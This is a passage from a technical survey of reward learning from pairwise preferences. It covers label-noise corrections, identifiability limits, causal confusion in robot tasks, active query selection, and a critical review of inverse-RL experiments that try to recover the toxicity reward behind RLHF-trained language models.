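| Gap | Logistic pull | Logistic pull with ε = 0.05 | Sigmoid pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
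| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

With the built-in error rate, a pair with a reward gap of −5 affects the weights about a ninth as strongly as before, because a wrong label is now the more likely explanation for such a large violation. If ε is right, the loss also undoes the compression of large gaps, and with enough data the recovered gaps approach the true ones. The loss corrects little when the wrong label is on a close pair. In the running example with a reversed B, it only changes the maximum-entropy weights from (0.63, −0.11) to about (0.62, −0.08), because the gap on the reversed pair is too small to suggest a wrong label.

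Researchers rarely know the flip rate ε, and it is hard to estimate because random flips and a higher temperature have similar effects. A true gap of 2 looks like 1.42 if 10% of labels are flipped, but also if no labels are flipped and the temperature is 1.4. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only by looking at pairs with large gaps. If people still get 10% of those pairs wrong, the errors are probably random flips.

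Another correction keeps the loss convex. Write ℓ(Δ) for the ordinary logistic loss and replace it with

((1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips at rate ε, equals ℓ(Δ) on the correct labels. For the logistic loss, it simplifies to ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε). The extra term slightly strengthens the gradient toward the labeled preference for every pair, by 0.125 when ε is 0.1. This includes pairs the reward badly violates, so the correction depends on having enough labels for the errors to cancel. With few labels, it could make a single wrong label more harmful.

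The sigmoid loss needs no estimate of ε. It is symmetric, meaning that the losses at Δ and −Δ always add up to the same number, in this case 1. If s(Δ) is the sigmoid loss, its average over random flips is

(1 − ε)s(Δ) + ε(1 − s(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε)s(Δ) + ε

The weights that minimise this also minimise the loss on the correct labels for any ε below a half. The hinge loss is also symmetric, but only while the gap is between −M and M, which is why B and its reverse cancelled.

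A loss that is both convex and symmetric over all gaps must be a straight line. With a norm penalty, such a loss gives weights proportional to the sum of the difference vectors, as both baselines do when the penalty is very heavy. Symmetric losses that avoid this problem are not convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. The sigmoid loss, one of these, also hardly responds to pairs that the reward gets badly wrong early in training, even if their labels are correct. Like the hinge loss, it recovers the direction of a preference but not its strength. With B's label reversed, it gives weights of about (0.64, 0.10), so courtesy no longer counts against an answer, but accuracy still counts more than six times as much.

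Label smoothing is a common remedy that works differently from these corrections. It treats each label as only partly certain, replacing ℓ(Δ) with (1 − α)ℓ(Δ) + αℓ(−Δ) for some small α. This keeps the weights finite and stops a model from becoming overconfident. But the new loss is exactly the average loss from reversing a fraction α of the labels at random, so smoothing compresses the gaps further instead of restoring them. That may be why *B-Pref* found that it didn't help with wrong labels. Gao and colleagues had similar results with other general-purpose restraints. A stronger pull towards the starting model didn't reduce the harm, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made performance significantly worse.

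### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Gao and colleagues had more success with filtering. They used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate confidence in each pair, then dropped pairs whose confidence fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but consistently improved the win rate when the errors came from the Bradley–Terry model or Gaussian noise. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data.

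Filtering didn't help against random flips, because they are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. The filter also calculated confidence from the reward model that defined the true preferences, an advantage unavailable in practice. It presumably used only the size of the gap between each pair's scores, since comparing the labels with the true scores would have exposed every random flip.

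Wang and colleagues had no true reward to check the labels against, so they trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the models' reward gaps, where the gap is the reward for the response labeled as preferred minus the reward for the other. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average gap, which means the models on average disagreed with labels they had trained on. To check whether low gaps indicated wrong labels, they had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps.

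They then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths markedly improved the models. Smoothing the labels of suspect pairs also helped, unlike the uniform smoothing in *B-Pref*. If annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, researchers could soften the doubtful labels without first training ten models. Yu and colleagues describe methods that turn such ratings into soft labels between 0 and 1.

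Language models trained on the corrected rewards were clearly better at handling harmful prompts, according to GPT-4, but improved less on requests for help. Training was also more stable. The language model drifted rapidly and erratically from its starting point late in training with the uncorrected reward, but drifted at a steady rate with the corrected ones.

Relabelling by vote works only if most of the labels are right. All ten models learned from the same annotators, so they would share any bias common in those annotators' labels. If most annotators favoured confident answers over correct ones, the vote would flag the careful minority's labels as errors, and reversing them would remove the evidence against the bias. Checking the labels with GPT-4 helps only to the extent that GPT-4 doesn't share the bias.

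## What happens when the comparisons carry little information?

Correcting every wrong label would not guarantee the right reward. All three labels in the original running example were correct, yet maximum entropy gave accuracy 2.5 times the weight of courtesy, because the three pairs contain little evidence about courtesy.

### Missing contrast

Suppose the preferred answers had been more accurate but no more courteous, so that the difference vectors were (2, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). The courtesy weight then drops out of every reward gap, so it affects neither loss, only the norm penalty, which is lowest when that weight is zero. Maximum margin with M = 1 returns (1, 0), and maximum entropy returns (0.84, 0).

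The zero weight on courtesy comes from the norm penalty rather than from any label, so it is not evidence that people don't care about courtesy. If one new answer is 0.1 units more accurate than another and 5 units less courteous, both fitted rewards score it higher, although its true reward is 4.9 lower. Without a norm penalty, gradient descent leaves the courtesy weight at its initial value. Two runs with the same data and loss can then end with different courtesy weights if they start from different random weights.

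The original three pairs contain some evidence about courtesy, but it is weak. We can see how weak by finding all the weights that order every pair correctly. Pair A requires θ₁ > 0 and pair B requires θ₁ + θ₂ > 0. The weights that meet both conditions form a cone, a wedge with its tip at zero, because multiplying the weights by a positive number never changes the order of two answers. Patel and colleagues draw such a cone to illustrate non-identifiability, the problem that several rewards explain the data equally well.

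The table gives the directions inside the cone as angles from the accuracy axis. Only accuracy counts at 0°, both features count equally at 45°, and only courtesy counts at 90°. At a negative angle, the reward penalises courtesy.

| Pairs in the data | Directions that order them correctly | Width of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| A | −90° to 90° | 180° |
| A and B | −45° to 90° | 135° |
| A, B and C | −45° to 90° | 135° |
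| A, B, C and (2, −1) | −45° to 63° | 108° |
| A, B, C, (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 27° to 63° | 37° |

Pair C doesn't narrow the cone, because any weights that order A and B correctly also order their sum correctly. The two added pairs help a lot because the preferred answer in each is better in one feature and worse in the other, so the label shows how much of one feature people will give up for the other. With both pairs in the data, maximum margin returns (1, 1) and maximum entropy returns (0.82, 0.68).

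The cone also shows which new comparisons the training pairs determine. They determine the order of a new pair with the vector (4, 2), because (4, 2) is pair A's vector plus twice pair B's. A pair with the vector (1, 2) is still undetermined, because the weights (1, −0.9) order A, B and C correctly but give this pair a negative gap. Both baselines give it a positive gap of about 1.5, with no indication that the training pairs don't determine its order.

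Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the data instead of just one. The set includes the useless all-zero reward, so anyone who needs a single reward still has to choose. They suggest using the maximum-margin idea again and picking the reward under which the expert's policy most outperforms a poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

### Near-ties

If we add a pair to A, B and C in which the preferred answer is 0.1 units more accurate and 0.1 units less courteous, its difference vector is (0.1, −0.1) and its true gap is zero, so the annotator's choice was effectively a coin toss.

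If maximum margin allows no slack and M = 1, the new pair requires θ₁ − θ₂ to be at least 10. Pair B still requires θ₁ + θ₂ to be at least 1, and the shortest weights that satisfy both are (5.5, −4.5). With this one trivial comparison added, courtesy goes from making up half of the reward to being heavily penalized. The effect is large because the two answers are so similar that only large weights can turn a feature difference of 0.1 into a reward gap of 1.

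Slack prevents most of the damage. With the usual slack penalty of 1, the near-tie can add at most its own difference vector to the weights, and the solution is (0.6, 0.4). The maximum-entropy weights move even less, from (0.79, 0.31) to (0.82, 0.27), because the model predicts a probability close to 50% for the near-tie and so adds only about half of the difference vector. However, both results depend on the norm penalty.

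| Penalty strength | Maximum margin, A to C | With the near-tie | Maximum entropy, A to C | With the near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.79, 0.31) | (0.82, 0.27) |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.50, −0.50) | (1.63, 0.82) | (1.88, 0.45) |
| 0.01 | (0.50, 0.50) | (5.50, −4.50) | (2.62, 1.54) | (5.33, −1.42) |

With a penalty of 0.01, both methods give courtesy a negative weight because of one coin toss. With no penalty, the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies, since (5.5, −4.5) orders all four pairs correctly. The logistic weights then slowly turn towards that direction, and only early stopping limits how far they turn.

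Labels from many people would cancel out unless the annotators tend to break ties the same way. Suppose there are 20 such near-ties and annotators always pick the slightly more accurate answer. Even with the penalty at full strength, maximum margin returns (2.5, −1.5) and maximum entropy returns (1.40, −0.57).

Dropping all near-ties would also discard information about the weights. If labels were always correct, pairs with small true gaps would be the best evidence about the ratio of the weights. The vectors (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1) both have a true gap of 0.1, and correct labels on both would narrow the cone to between 42° and 48°. But people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1 would label each of them correctly only 52.5% of the time. A pair is useful when it combines a large trade-off between features with a gap that people can see.

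### Features that vary together

Suppose answers also have a length, and in every pair the length difference equals the accuracy difference. With length as the third feature, the difference vectors become (2, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 3). People don't care about length, so the true weights are (1, 1, 0).

The pairs determine only the sum of the accuracy and length weights. The norm penalty splits that sum equally, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. Maximum margin returns (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and maximum entropy returns (0.53, 0.25, 0.53). If a padded answer is 10 units longer than its rival and 1 unit less accurate, its true reward is 1 lower, but both methods score it at least 3 higher. Testing the rewards on new pairs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, since length and accuracy would still vary together.

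Researchers call it causal confusion when a model comes to depend on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a well-known case from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

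Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a predefined true reward. They generated behaviour of varying quality by adding random actions to a well-trained policy. They then labelled 52,326 pairs according to the true reward and fitted a neural network with the logistic loss, which amounts to the maximum-entropy baseline with a nonlinear reward. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

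| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and spinning fast enough produced a far higher learned reward than reaching could.

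In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The network learned to reduce the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Both fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head.

Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds improved the reaching policy almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature, the spoon's position, is one the reward needs. Leaving out a relevant feature was just as harmful. When the network could not see the food, the feeding policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and the spoon spilled its contents before reaching the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time,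 so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

Wrong labels made the confusion worse. When simulated annotators chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and so sometimes mislabeled pairs, the learned reward was at least as accurate on new pairs as with perfect annotators, but the resulting policy was far worse. In some runs, more accurate rewards produced worse policies than less accurate ones.

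Tien and colleagues studied robots with at most a few dozen background features, and they did not test the hinge loss. But the hinge loss uses the same gaps between the compared options as the logistic loss, so switching to it adds no evidence for separating features that vary together. The risk of confusing such features seems at least as great for language models, whose hidden representations contain thousands of features that nobody chose.

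### How the mix of pairs changes the result

Two experiments on toxic text varied the mix of data but kept the task the same. In an appendix, Patel and colleagues fixed the total number of pairs and varied the share that contained one toxic and one non-toxic output. Most of the other pairs contained two non-toxic outputs. The researchers scored each recovered reward by STARC, which measures distance from the true reward (lower is better), and repeated the test with five random seeds.

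Every method improved as the share of toxic-against-non-toxic pairs grew. The paper's proposed method had no advantage over the baselines at the lowest shares and was sometimes slightly worse.

We would expect this from the earlier examples. Two non-toxic outputs get similar scores from the toxicity classifier, so the label, which only records which model wrote which output, is nearly random with respect to toxicity. Any other difference between the two models' writing can then dominate the learned reward. But part of the decline may come from the measure. The researchers report STARC on the training data, so each mix was presumably scored on its own outputs, and when few of those are toxic, there is less variation in the true reward to match.

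Joselowitz and colleagues tested a maximum-margin method on short sentences that describe someone with a toxic or a non-toxic adjective. In one test they kept the non-toxic examples fixed and added toxic ones. Precision, the share of sentences placed in a class that belong there, rose from 0.64 with no toxic examples to a peak of 0.74. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, also rose steadily. In the other test they kept the toxic examples fixed and added non-toxic ones, and both precision and Kendall's tau fell. Recall, the share of sentences in a class that the reward classifies correctly, stayed high throughout.

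They suggest that the extra non-toxic sentences were redundant or made the labels more ambiguous. Their loss function may also be part of the explanation. It is Ng and Russell's score with the sign reversed, so pairs that the reward already orders correctly keep influencing the weights, and many similar pairs can outweigh a few informative ones.

If we add ten more pairs identical to A to the running example, they provide no evidence about courtesy. They have no effect under the hinge loss, so maximum margin still returns (0.5, 0.5). Maximum entropy moves to (1.42, 0.18), which makes accuracy count about eight times as much as courtesy. The redundant pairs make its recovered reward worse, even though every label is correct.

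Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that a small set of clearly contrasting examples is better than a large repetitive one, and both experiments fit that conclusion. The same proportions may not suit other tasks. Toxic and non-toxic adjectives are about as easy to tell apart as any two kinds of text, and contrast between the two classes can't reveal finer distinctions, such as whether an insult is worse than a threat.

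### What unlimited pairs leave open

Better data can remove all of the problems described so far, but some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse this ambiguity in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by grouping rewards that would produce exactly the same data. No method can use that data to distinguish between rewards in the same group. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group gives the same result in the intended use.

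Preference pairs can't determine a constant added to every reward. When both answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, so it could be 10 for a cooking question and −3 for a medical one. If RLHF training reached its optimum, it would produce the same model whatever the constants are, because they cancel out of the aligned model's probabilities.

The constants matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Researchers often test recovered rewards by using a single threshold to sort text into toxic and non-toxic, which relies on such comparisons. A reward that depends only on features of the output is less vulnerable to this problem, because a constant for cooking prompts can enter only through features that distinguish cooking answers from others.

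A shift may also explain some of the variety that Joselowitz and colleagues found among their rewards. They kept the reward from each of 60 passes through training. Eight of those from the 70-million-parameter model classified text about equally well, but some gave non-toxic sentences high positive scores while others gave toxic sentences strongly negative ones. Shifting scores of 10 and 0 down by 10 gives 0 and −10, with the same gap between them. The researchers regard the variety as a strength because they think each reward reflects a different human preference. But all 60 rewards came from one training process on one dataset, so their differences reflect the length of training more than differences among people.

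How much comparisons reveal about the size of reward gaps depends on how people choose. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 10. People who never make mistakes would make the same choices if the rewards were 0, 9 and 10, because their choices depend only on the order. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, they prefer the middle answer to the worst one 73% of the time with the first set of rewards and 99.99% of the time with the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, noisy choices of this form leave less ambiguity about the rewards than perfect ones.

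They stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, with enough judgments of each pair to measure its probability precisely. The temperature must also be known, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability the same. If it is unknown, the data determine the reward gaps only up to scale.

Assuming that the reward is linear supplies some of the information that perfect choices leave out. With enough variety in the pairs, correct labels can narrow the cone of possible weights to a single direction, which fixes the ratios between the weights. This extra information is only as reliable as the assumption of linearity.

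Comparisons of finished answers also do not determine how the reward is distributed across the tokens. Skalse and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments, including comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, would determine both this distribution and the constants for every step that can occur. However, annotators probably could not give a meaningful judgment when comparing one token with no text.

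### The wrong model of choice

Noise is informative when its form is known, but it can be misleading when the model assumes the wrong form. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate problem from ambiguity, in which several rewards remain possible. A wrong model of choice can exclude the true reward and leave a false one in its place. They consider it unrealistic ever to have an error-free model of human choice, so they work out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

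A wrong temperature is a mild error if it is the same for all pairs, since it changes only the scale of the reward. The error is more serious if people judge some features more consistently than others. Suppose accuracy and courtesy each have a true weight of 1, but people judge accuracy with a temperature of 0.5 and courtesy, which is harder to assess, with a temperature of 2. Some pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and others by one unit of courtesy.

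A maximum-entropy fit that assumes τ = 1 for every comparison will recover weights of 2 and 0.5 from unlimited data. An answer that is 1 unit more accurate but 2 units less courteous than the alternative then scores 1 higher, although its true reward is 1 lower. The fitted reward orders all the training pairs correctly, and more labels would only make the wrong weights more precise. Maximum margin doesn't use the probabilities, so it would return equal weights here, but only because the two kinds of pair happen to have equal feature differences.

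Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the model of choice together from the same behaviour always allows degenerate solutions if the algorithm favours simple explanations. They also cite an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which errors in the model of choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the model reduced those errors. A more accurate model of choice is therefore worth having even if a perfect one is impossible.

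### Letting people call a tie

The simplest remedy for near-ties is to stop forcing a choice. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, let people answer "About Equal". They add a number δ, the smallest difference that people readily notice, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P(second preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ))

The remaining probability goes to "About Equal". With δ = 1, people call a tie 46% of the time when the gap is zero and 10% of the time when it is 3. With δ = 0, they never call a tie, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

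A tie label is evidence that two answers have similar rewards, which can be very informative when the answers differ a great deal. Suppose one answer is 3 units more accurate than another and 3 units less courteous, so their true rewards are equal. If the annotator must choose and picks the more accurate answer, adding this pair to A, B and C moves the maximum-entropy weights to (0.93, 0.09), so accuracy counts about ten times as much as courtesy. If the annotator can call a tie, the model with δ = 1 gives (0.88, 0.78), which is close to the true ratio of 1:1.

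The standard hinge loss cannot represent a tie. Entering the tie as one vote for each answer leaves maximum margin at (0.5, 0.5), because the two votes cancel, as B and its reverse did.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Researchers can also choose which pairs to label instead of relying on those already in a dataset. An algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and looks for the pair whose label would narrow that set most. In robotics, a popular rule was volume removal, which favours the pair expected to eliminate the largest share of the plausible weights.

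Bıyık and colleagues found that this rule gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. Whatever the weights, the model predicts that a person will choose each of two identical options half the time. Either answer therefore halves the probability of every candidate, which the rule counts as removing half of the volume. But the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same, so the answer provides no information. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the rule works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other pair before finding a pair of identical trajectories.

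Their alternative is information gain, the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. For identical options, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. The table compares the two rules when τ = 1 and the weights are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (1, 1).

| Difference vector | Gap under (1, 0) | Gap under (1, 1) | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
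|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| (0.1, −0.2) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.002 bits |
| (2, −4) | 2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| (3, 1), pair C | 3 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.005 bits |

Volume removal correctly rejects pair C, whose answer is predictable, but it can't distinguish among the first three. Information gain picks the third, where the two candidates disagree and a person could answer with some confidence.

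In simulations of four robot tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen true rewards, information gain learned the reward weights faster than volume removal, whether or not the simulated people could declare a tie. Information gain and the tie option each reduced the number of wrong answers. In a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, participants found information gain's questions easier. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour it produced. The method stops asking when no remaining question is informative enough to justify asking it.

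The two baselines can't use information gain without modification, because each returns one set of weights and the calculation needs a distribution over them. Information gain also depends on the assumed model of how people choose, so a wrong model can lead the algorithm to select the wrong comparisons. Any selection rule is also limited to the pairs available. If every accurate answer in the pool is also long, someone has to write short accurate answers before a comparison can separate accuracy from length.

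The comparisons that would expose a mistake in the reward may not exist until a policy has exploited it. In the reaching experiment, a single comparison between an arm that spins and an arm that reaches its target would have counted heavily against the reward, but the training data contained no arm spinning that fast. Tien and colleagues therefore recommend collecting preferences in rounds, so that people also judge the behaviour that the current reward encourages.

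## How well do the two baselines recover the reward behind a trained language model?

Tien and colleagues could tell that their robots had learned the wrong rewards because they had defined the true ones themselves. Researchers who study language models can gain the same advantage by choosing the reward that a model trains on, then checking whether IRL recovers it from the model's outputs. The test has four steps:

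1. Choose a reward, usually an existing classifier or reward model, and train a base language model on it with RLHF.
2. Give the base model and the trained model the same prompts and pair their outputs, marking the trained model's output as preferred.
3. Fit a reward to the pairs with maximum margin or maximum entropy, without using the chosen reward.
4. Compare the fitted reward with the chosen one.

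The "true reward" in this test is whatever the model trained on.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Most tests so far have used a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and researchers have compared rewards in five main ways:

- Accuracy is the share of texts that the recovered reward puts in the right class, toxic or non-toxic, once a threshold divides its scores in two.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low.
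- AUC is the chance that a random non-toxic text scores higher than a random toxic one. It needs no threshold, and guessing gives 0.5.
- STARC is a distance between the two sets of scores that ignores shift and scale.
- Toxicity after retraining is how often a model produces toxic text after RLHF on the recovered reward.

The first three measure only whether the reward separates two classes, so a badly wrong reward can do perfectly on all of them. Suppose the true and recovered rewards score four comments as follows.

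| Comment | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A thank-you | 3 | 1 |
| A plain remark | 2 | 4 |
| An insult | −1 | −4 |
| A threat | −4 | −1 |

With a threshold of zero, the recovered reward classifies every comment correctly, so its accuracy, F1 and AUC are perfect. But it scores a threat much higher than an insult. If a base model answered some prompt only with insults and threats, RLHF on this reward would make threats more common.

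STARC detects this error. Patel and colleagues compute it by subtracting the average from each set of scores, dividing by the sum of the absolute values, and adding up the differences:

s = (r − mean of r) / (sum of |r − mean of r|)

STARC = sum over outputs of |s(recovered) − s(true)|

In the example, both averages are zero and both sums of absolute values are 10. The true scores become (0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.4) and the recovered ones (0.1, 0.4, −0.4, −0.1), so the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1. The distance is 0 at its lowest and 2 for the exact negative of the true reward. If the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, STARC is about √(2(1 − ρ)). An unrelated reward would then get about 1.4, and one with a correlation of 0.9 would get about 0.45.

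The measure comes from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, who were dissatisfied with the usual checks. A test set only covers texts like those in it, and a model trained on the recovered reward will start to write different ones. Retraining a model is expensive, and a bad result could be the fault of either the reward or the training. They prove that a small STARC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. If a model moves from one policy to another that the recovered reward rates at least as highly, then

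loss of true reward ≤ U × (true reward of the best policy − true reward of the worst policy) × STARC

where U is the same for every pair of rewards. They also prove the converse, that a large distance always makes some such loss possible. In small random environments, the version with absolute values had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual loss.

This guarantee doesn't carry over in full to Patel and colleagues' version. Skalse and colleagues cover every possible output, whereas a language model's evaluators can only score a sample. The two rewards could agree on that sample and differ on text that neither model has written yet. Skalse and colleagues' method also removes any shift in reward that doesn't affect which policy is better. For single answers, that means subtracting the average reward for each prompt, but Patel and colleagues subtract one average across all outputs. Their version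 can therefore penalise a recovered reward for prompt-specific constants that preference pairs can't reveal.

Absolute values of STARC are also hard to compare between papers. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from samples in a simulated robot-arm task, a reward equivalent to the true one came out at 0.90 instead of 0, which they think is probably due to noise in the estimate. The exact opposite of the true reward came out at 1.71 instead of 2, so the order was still correct.

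### Maximum margin on two small models

Joselowitz and colleagues applied maximum-margin IRL to two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. They used Jigsaw, a public dataset of online comments that people labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They trained on 1,500 comments and tested on 500, with equal numbers of each class. The recovered reward was a single linear layer on top of the language model's frozen representation. Training ran for 60 passes, each with 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences.

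They report that the recovered rewards classified 84.15% and 88.52% of sentences correctly, slightly better than the true reward did. The test results look less favourable in an appendix that breaks them down by class.

| Result | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Main reported accuracy | 84.15% | 88.52% |
| Main reported F1 | 82.36% | 86.19% |
| Non-toxic sentences classified correctly | 99.2% | 74.0% |
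| Toxic sentences classified correctly | 50.0% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy implied by these two rates | 74.6% | 84.6% |

The smaller model's reward missed half of the toxic sentences, and the larger model's reward wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. The main accuracy figures can't come from a single run on the 500 test sentences, because accuracy would then be a multiple of 0.2%. In their abstract, Joselowitz and colleagues claim "up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences", which fits the 84.6% better than the 88.52%. Jigsaw's labels are also judgments of toxicity rather than preferences between two outputs.

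The choice of threshold may explain the difference. Joselowitz and colleagues report average scores of 11.06 for toxic sentences and 1.07 for non-toxic ones with the 70M model, and 7.10 and −18.63 with the 410M model. The two classes are almost certainly swapped in the text, since they also write in the same passage that the 410M model gives toxic sentences large negative rewards. If we swap the classes back and assume that the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of zero would correctly classify 97% of non-toxic and 41% of toxic sentences for the 70M model, and 77% and 97% for the 410M model. These rates are close to those in the appendix.

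With the same averages and spreads, a threshold of about 5.6 would raise the smaller model's accuracy to about 83%, and a threshold of about −5.7 would raise the larger model's to about 91%. The main figures may therefore come from tuned thresholds. Adding a constant to every score leaves the gap within each pair unchanged, so the pairwise loss doesn't keep the boundary between the classes at zero. Accuracy thus depends partly on the choice of threshold, which the pairs can't determine.

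It is also unclear which loss Joselowitz and colleagues used. Their printed formula is Ng and Russell's score with the sign reversed, which gives −x for a positive reward gap x and −2x for a negative one. They call this a margin loss, but it has no required margin and no lower bound, so the length of training determines the size of the scores. Their description of the training, however, gives a minimum margin and a penalty factor, both set to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. Neither setting appears in the formula, whose penalty factor is 2. The results may come from a proper hinge loss or from something closer to Ng and Russell's score, and the two can favour quite different weights.

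### Did the reward come from the model or from the labels?

A recovery test should measure agreement with the true reward, and accuracy on human labels is only a substitute. The reward recovered from the 410M model classified 72.0% of the test sentences the same way as the true reward. That is a weak result, because labeling every sentence non-toxic would have given 64.2% agreement.

In another 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward matched the human labels and the true reward did not. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that the recovered reward detects some forms of toxicity better. But if the aim is to find out which reward the model was trained on, each of these cases is an error. It is also hard to see how a reward inferred only from a model's behaviour would be right so often where the model's own training reward was wrong.

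A likely explanation is that the recovered reward learned about toxicity from the labels. In their method section, Joselowitz and colleagues describe pairing a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the base model. But in the training details, they describe drawing toxic and non-toxic sentences from the pool of 1,500 labelled comments, so that the method learns from "perfect demonstrations". If labelled comments stood in for the models' outputs, the procedure trained an ordinary toxicity classifier on human labels, and we can learn little about IRL from its accuracy. Even the procedure in the method section selects outputs by toxicity, which gives the method information that an auditor without a toxicity classifier wouldn't have.

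The retraining results support this explanation. Joselowitz and colleagues retrained each model with the recovered reward and measured how often it produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The figures are averages over 15 random seeds, except those for the starting models.

| Version of the model | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.38% | 23.65% |
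| RLHF with the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
| RLHF with a reward from a poorly trained model | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as the true one, by roughly half. For the larger model, the true reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so matching it is weak evidence that the reward was recovered well.

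This small reduction also limits what IRL could have learned from the larger model's outputs. If we treat these percentages as each model's rate of toxic outputs and assume that the two outputs in a pair are independent, we can calculate how often the trained model wrote the non-toxic output in pairs with exactly one toxic output. It did so 66% of the time for the 70M model but only 52% for the 410M model. The 410M labels would then be almost random with respect to toxicity, yet the reported recovery was more accurate for that model. Training on labelled comments would explain this, because the comments don't depend on how much RLHF changed the model.

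A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the intended test. Joselowitz and colleagues trained a 70M model to complete sentences such as "The neighbour is" with an adjective, then used RLHF to reward non-toxic adjectives. Toxic adjectives fell from 151 of 500 completions to none. The reward recovered by comparing the model's non-toxic outputs with toxic ones from before RLHF had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its Kendall's tau with the true reward was 0.40, which is better than it looks because the true reward was 0.5 for non-toxic adjectives and −0.5 for toxic ones, plus random noise. If the researchers ranked adjectives by these noisy scores, even a reward that separated the two classes perfectly would have reached only about 0.5, because it couldn't predict the random order within each class.

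### Recovery after poor RLHF

Joselowitz and colleagues also tried to recover rewards from models whose RLHF had gone badly. Most of these models' outputs were about as toxic after training as before. The reward recovered from the 70M model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, so it was right half the time. The reward from the 410M model correctly identified 97.6% of non-toxic sentences but only 18.4% of toxic ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%.

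One would expect recovery to fail here, because if RLHF hardly changed a model's behaviour, the pairs contain little evidence about the reward behind it. Neither baseline can make up for that. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that developers could use a failed recovery as a sign that RLHF didn't work. Retraining on the recovered rewards also made the smaller model more toxic than it was at the start.

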